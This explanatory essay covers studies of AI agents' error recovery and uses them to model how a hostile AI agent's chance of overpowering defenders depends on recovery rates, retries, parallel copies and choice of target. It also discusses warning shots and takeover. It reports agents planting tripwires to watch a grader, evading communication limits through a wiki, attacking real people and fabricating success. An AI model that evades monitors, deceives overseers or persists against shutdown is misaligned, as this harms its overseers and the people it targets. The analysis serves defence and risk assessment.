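Duan and colleagues studied 1,403 errors that agents made while using ordinary software and websites. In one case, an agent booking a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the problem at the next step and was back on the airline's site three steps later.

On desktop tasks, the agents recovered from 54.8 percent of their errors without help. The rate was 45.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65.9 percent for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half of the recoveries took two steps or fewer, though the slowest took 78. On web tasks, an agent using GPT-5 recovered from 32.8 percent of its errors. The records of those runs had no screenshots, so the researchers may have missed some recoveries.

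Many of these errors were visible on the screen as soon as the agent made them. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) studied errors that can go unnoticed, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line, which produces a success message. They collected 129 errors that agents had made by themselves, saved the situation just after each one, and had twelve models continue from there with different amounts of help. A full recovery meant correcting the error, finishing the task and damaging nothing else. In tasks with a user, the model also had to follow the rules and tell the user about the error.

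| Help given | GPT-6.1 Sol, error corrected | GPT-6.1 Sol, full recovery | All twelve models, error corrected | All twelve models, full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Told that an error had occurred | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Told which action was wrong | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Told how to repair it | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the twelve, did not attempt one of the three sets of tasks, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the averages.

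Telling the models that something was wrong, or even where, made almost no difference to most of them. This counts against the reply, which assumes that an agent will correct its course once it observes a mistake. Giving the models a repair plan, so that they didn't have to work out the way back themselves, helped much more, but even then GPT-6.1 Sol left most errors uncorrected.

The rates are low partly because many of the errors were hard or impossible to undo. Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of the 129 errors had no fix and could not find one for another 57. GPT-6.1 Sol faced 37 errors with a known fix and fully recovered from 54 percent of them when it had a repair plan.

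The definition of recovery also includes steps a hostile agent would not need to take, such as telling its victim about its mistakes and correcting them. An agent can succeed without recovering in this sense. In one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that reached their goal left the original error in place, sometimes including a duplicate payment.

In other cases, observation comes too late. Dokme and colleagues followed 30 runs state by state to find when repair became impossible. Nine errors were impossible to repair as soon as the agent had taken the wrong action. Fourteen others were still repairable at the end of the run, so better observation could have helped only with errors like those.

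These studies used mistakes that agents made on their own, whereas *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) injected faults that corrupted a model's output. When a fault produced a malformed tool call, agents recovered in between 3.3 and 25.9 percent of cases. Some noticed that the change they wanted had not happened, while others rewrote the call after comparing it with the tool's specification. Agents never recovered when the fault made the model repeat a single token until it reached its output limit, because the test ended any run in which the agent took no valid action.

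A model's recovery rate can change with how it is told about an error. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, varied where the error message appeared in the conversation and what guidance came with it, among other things. On explicitly reported errors, their method raised success by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. It brought no measurable gain on 24 tasks that included silent data corruption. A better harness may therefore help an agent get past an obstacle it can see, but is less likely to help when an opponent has secretly falsified its data.

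Training can also raise the recovery rate. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) trained a model on 8,577 examples of successful recovery, which made it better at recovering from both its own kind of errors and those of other agents. But neither the trained model nor the original completed any task when it took control 20 or more steps after the error, by which time the consequences had spread.

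### What the recovery rate does to a long task

Recovery rates matter so much because a long task gives an agent many chances to fail. The formula for the taxi trips carries over to any task of *n* independent steps. If resistance disturbs each step with probability *d*, the agent gets past a disturbance with probability *r*, and nothing else goes wrong, the chance of success is

*S* = (1 − *d*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

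If a 40-step task has a 10 percent chance of a disturbance at each step, an agent that recovers from 10 percent of disturbances has about a 2 percent chance of success. That chance rises to about 67 percent if the agent recovers from 90 percent of disturbances, and to about 96 percent if it recovers from 99 percent.

At the 54.8 percent recovery rate that Duan and colleagues measured on desktop tasks, the agent would succeed in about 16 percent of its attempts. At the 32.8 percent rate from web tasks, it would succeed in about 6 percent. It would need a recovery rate of about 83 percent to succeed in half.

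These estimates are rough because *r* is the chance that a disturbance doesn't ruin the attempt, while the researchers measured how often agents resolved particular errors. *r* can be higher or lower than that rate. In Duan and colleagues' data, agents completed 20.6 percent of the tasks in which they recovered from none of their errors, and 60.0 percent of those in which they recovered from all of them. Nobody chose the errors to cause trouble, so a clever opponent might push *r* well below these estimates.

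### Trying again

An agent that usually fails may still succeed eventually if failure leaves it free to try again. Let *c* be the probability that a failed attempt ends the whole campaign, for instance because the defenders shut the agent down. The agent succeeds at the first attempt with probability *S*. Otherwise, with probability (1 − *S*)(1 − *c*), it fails but can start again with the same prospects as before. Its chance of eventual success, *E*, therefore satisfies *E* = *S* + (1 − *S*)(1 − *c*)*E*, which gives

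*E* = *S* / (*S* + *c*(1 − *S*))

This table shows the results for the same 40-step task:

| Recovery rate | Success in one attempt | Eventual success, *c* = 1% | Eventual success, *c* = 10% | Eventual success, *c* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 70% | 19% | 4% |
| 50% | 13% | 94% | 60% | 23% |
| 90% | 67% | over 99% | 95% | 80% |
| 99% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% | 98% |

An agent that fails 98 percent of its attempts can win 70 percent of its campaigns if only one failure in a hundred ends the campaign. Such a campaign lasts about 30 attempts on average, so the agent must be persistent. If half of all failures end the campaign, the same agent wins less than 5 percent of the time.

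Being able to retry multiplies the agent's odds of success by 1/*c*. So a defender who blocks the agent but leaves it free to return achieves much less than one who blocks it and then removes its access. A licensing office that rejects a form usually allows another application, so *c* is low, although each attempt may take weeks. An alarm in a company network can make *c* high if somebody responds to it. When the open-source maintainer refused the Mythos 5 agent's code, that attempt ended, but the agent continued until the people running the test stopped it.

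The formula assumes that the agent can tell when it has failed. *Failure as a Process* (2026) casts doubt on this for coding agents that work through the command line. Only 18 percent of their failed runs ended soon after success became impossible. Most agents kept going, and they often fabricated a success. An agent that wrongly concludes it has succeeded won't retry, and an intruder that keeps working on a hopeless route gives the defenders more time to notice it.

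### When every attempt fails in the same way

The most serious objection to the retry calculation is that attempts may not be independent. An agent with a blind spot may fail at the same point every time. For example, a commuter who is wrongly certain that the pool is north of her office will keep going north and fail to find it.

Dokme and colleagues' results show that failures cluster on particular errors. Of the 57 errors with a known fix, 12 remained uncorrected in every run, regardless of the model or the help it had. Three of these came from a set of 19 in which the twelve models, given a repair plan, corrected about 31 percent of the errors on average. If every error had been equally hard, the chance that all twelve models would miss a particular one would have been about 1 percent, and the expected number of such errors among the 19 would have been about 0.2. Differences in the models'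 abilities would make both figures smaller. However, every model can also fail to correct an error because the repair is difficult or requires information that is hard to find, so the clustering doesn't prove that the models share a wrong belief.

Retrying can lose most of its benefit when failures cluster on certain targets. Suppose an agent succeeds in 2.3 percent of attempts on average across all targets. A blind spot makes it fail every time against 95 percent of them, and it succeeds in 46 percent of attempts against the rest. If it must keep attacking one randomly chosen target, and each failure has a 1 percent chance of ending its attempts, its chance of eventual success is about 5 percent. If every attempt had an independent 2.3 percent chance of success, that chance would be 70 percent.

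But if the agent can pick a new target at random after each failure, the attempts are independent again and its chance returns to 70 percent, even if it doesn't understand its own blind spot. If it can also recognise the 5 percent of targets where its world model is good, it can choose those and will almost certainly succeed.

Whether resistance works therefore depends partly on what the agent wants. An agent that has to steal a particular company's designs can't choose its target, but one that needs money or computing power can look for whoever defends them worst. If a company drives off the second kind of agent, the public may be no safer, because the agent moves to a weaker victim. The test agents that turned from simulated targets to real people may likewise have switched because they met an obstacle.

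Running many copies gives an agent a similar advantage. If a hundred copies start at once, each with an independent 2.3 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 90 percent. Defenders can't prevent this by shutting down each copy after it fails. However, copies of one model share its blind spots, so all hundred may fail for the same reason unless they have different information or choose different targets.

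Agents can also pass on what they learn. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* describes how, in the OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, some agents planted hidden tripwires to observe what they took to be the grader and relayed the results to others. They knew this could end their own runs. Resistance was therefore less likely to end the group's campaign than to stop any one agent.

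### Who learns faster

The formulas so far hold the chance of success constant, although both sides can learn from a failed attempt. Suppose the agent starts at 2.3 percent and the defenders learn enough from each failure to cut its next chance by a tenth. Its chance of ever succeeding is then only about 21 percent, even with unlimited attempts. If the agent's chance instead grows by a tenth after each failure, it is more likely than not to succeed within 15 attempts. If neither side learns, reaching better-than-even odds takes 30 attempts.

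Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the changes Hugging Face made after a successful attack. The company replaced the affected credentials, tightened the controls on its clusters and improved its alerts so that a serious warning now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. These measures make it more likely that someone will catch an intruder, whether or not the intruder's world model is fragmented, but they came after the damage. War on the Rocks describes this as a general difficulty, because AI systems can adapt and coordinate at machine speed while institutions investigate afterwards.

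Defenders can practise against a publicly available AI system, as the Go researchers did against KataGo, but not against one that stays hidden until it attacks. By then, the hidden agent may have practised extensively against the defences, because many network defences are commercial software that anyone can install in a test network.

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so during a campaign it has to learn from its notes and the text it receives. Van Duijn and colleagues say this kind of learning is becoming more important. Duan and colleagues' data contain some signs of it. After an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0 percent of later errors of the same type in that task, compared with 47.5 percent of errors of a different type. But some types of error are easy to correct, and an agent that learned nothing would recover from those both times,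 so the gap probably overstates what the agents learned.

Defenders have fragmented world models too. Few people in a large company know every machine on its network, and the security team may learn of a forgotten server only when an intruder uses it. Experts can also misjudge the attacker, as AISI did when it predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through Zero Energy. The outcome therefore depends partly on which side finds the other's blind spots first. Defenders have the advantage of being able to search their own network before anyone attacks it, but they have to find nearly all of its weaknesses because the agent may need only one.

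### Faulty agents that attack early

The same questions come up in the debate about whether AI systems could one day overpower people. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines a "warning shot" as a public display of misalignment (an AI system acting against the intentions of its developers or users) that does not threaten human existence. According to the post, early arguments about AI risk often included the assumption that no such warning would come before a catastrophe, but this assumption now looks weaker, partly because AI systems' abilities have turned out to be so uneven.

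Uneven abilities lead to an argument that resistance would protect people because the first hostile systems would be bad judges of their own chances:

1. A system that plans to seize power has to decide when it is strong enough to succeed.
2. This is very hard to estimate, because it depends on how the rest of the world would respond.
3. If there are many such systems, their estimates will differ, and the most overconfident one will act first.
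4. It will probably fail, and people will then know about the danger before a more competent system is ready.

For instance, suppose a hundred systems each need five years to prepare, and their estimates of this time are normally distributed around the correct value with a standard deviation of one year. The lowest estimate will typically be about 2.5 years, so the first attack comes when the attacker is only halfway ready. With three systems, the lowest estimate would typically be 4.2 years.

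The argument depends on the systems making different mistakes. A hundred copies of one model might all arrive at the same estimate, leaving no reckless outlier to alert anybody. Caution would also weaken the argument. If every system waited three years longer than it thought necessary, even the first attack would typically come after 5.5 years, when the attacker was ready. But waiting is also risky for a hostile system, because a rival could act first or its developers could replace it.

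A system of this kind would fail because it overestimated its own strength, which is only one of the errors a fragmented world model can contain. An agent with a patchy understanding of most things but an accurate estimate of its own abilities would not attack early.

### Resilience without assuming a confused opponent

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect a system's faults to show up, but in ordinary use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally and broke traffic laws or stole, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a system that lacks common sense would fail long before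 it could cause a catastrophe.

The taxi experiment weakens this part of their argument. Like the shortest-path network, an AI system could pass routine tests for years and not encounter the equivalent of a serious detour until people already depended on it.

Their case for resilience is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how an AI system fails. They define resilience as a society's capacity to deal with harm, which includes making a shock less likely to cause harm and limiting the damage if it does. They want the main defences outside the AI model, where an attack would arrive. Filters that catch fraudulent emails, for instance, work against both human and AI fraudsters. They also want defenders to have powerful AI, so that they can find and repair weaknesses first. In the retry calculation, such measures lower *S* and raise *c*, and would do so even against an agent with a perfect world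 model.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of these policies are risky. Releasing models openly would help more people defend themselves, but it could make a superintelligent system (one far more capable than humans) harder to control. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject after the intrusions of summer 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they present their view as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They list several incidents, including one in which OpenAI agents got around limits on communication by leaving messages on an old wiki. They say many people in AI safety see the incidents as a sign that alignment is in crisis and expect alignment to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. If agents do learn to reason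 covertly, defenders will find it harder to stop an agent before its next attempt, because they won't see what it is planning.

### Agents that wait

People who expect superintelligence often predict that a dangerous system would not attack early. As Narayanan and Kapoor summarise this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, the system would appear to share its developers' aims during testing, easily defeat attempts to detect its deception, and wait until it had enough power. They reply that deception is an engineering problem. They argue that developers already test for it and can inspect a system's inner workings, and that better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

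A system that waits for the right moment needs to predict what the people who might stop it monitor, how quickly they would respond and who would believe a warning. The argument about resistance assumes agents with fragmented models, so it does not apply to a system that understands people this accurately. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a system could become that capable and still have large gaps in its understanding of people and institutions. KataGo combines great skill at Go with a serious blind spot, but Go is a much narrower domain.

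Patience and retries are also hard to combine. If the system's first open attack would lead people to shut it down, *c* is close to 1 and its chance of eventual success is hardly better than its chance in a single attempt, so it gains little from the advantages that help a persistent burglar. In the 40-step example, it would have to recover from about 99 in 100 disturbances to have a 96 percent chance of winning. It could try to improve its odds by practising in simulations or on small crimes that people would blame on somebody else, but simulations would help only to the extent that they modelled the defenders accurately.

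### Whether people would use the warning

Even a visible failure protects people only if they respond to it. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers its own question with "Maybe" and adds that people must prepare now if they want to make use of any warning shots. It recalls the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers could work out exactly what had gone wrong, and six of the seven craft they later sent to land on the Moon did so. It contrasts this with AI systems that behave in ways nobody predicted. If defenders cannot find out why an agent attacked or why it failed, they will learn little from the episode.

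*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* disputes the hope that smaller disasters will persuade the public without further effort. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* counts a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action. People may reasonably disagree about what a failed attack means, since one person may see proof of danger where another sees a bug that the company has since fixed. Repeated failures could even make people complacent if they conclude that AI attackers are always incompetent.

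A failed attempt can also do great harm. An intruder that never gets its ransom may still leave a hospital without its records, and a system that fails to seize power could kill many people in the attempt. In the campaign where each attempt has a 2.3 percent chance of success and one failure in a hundred is final, the agent fails about 30 times on average and has a 70 percent chance of eventually winning. If each failure does a fortieth as much damage as a success would, the expected harm from failures is slightly greater than the expected harm from success.
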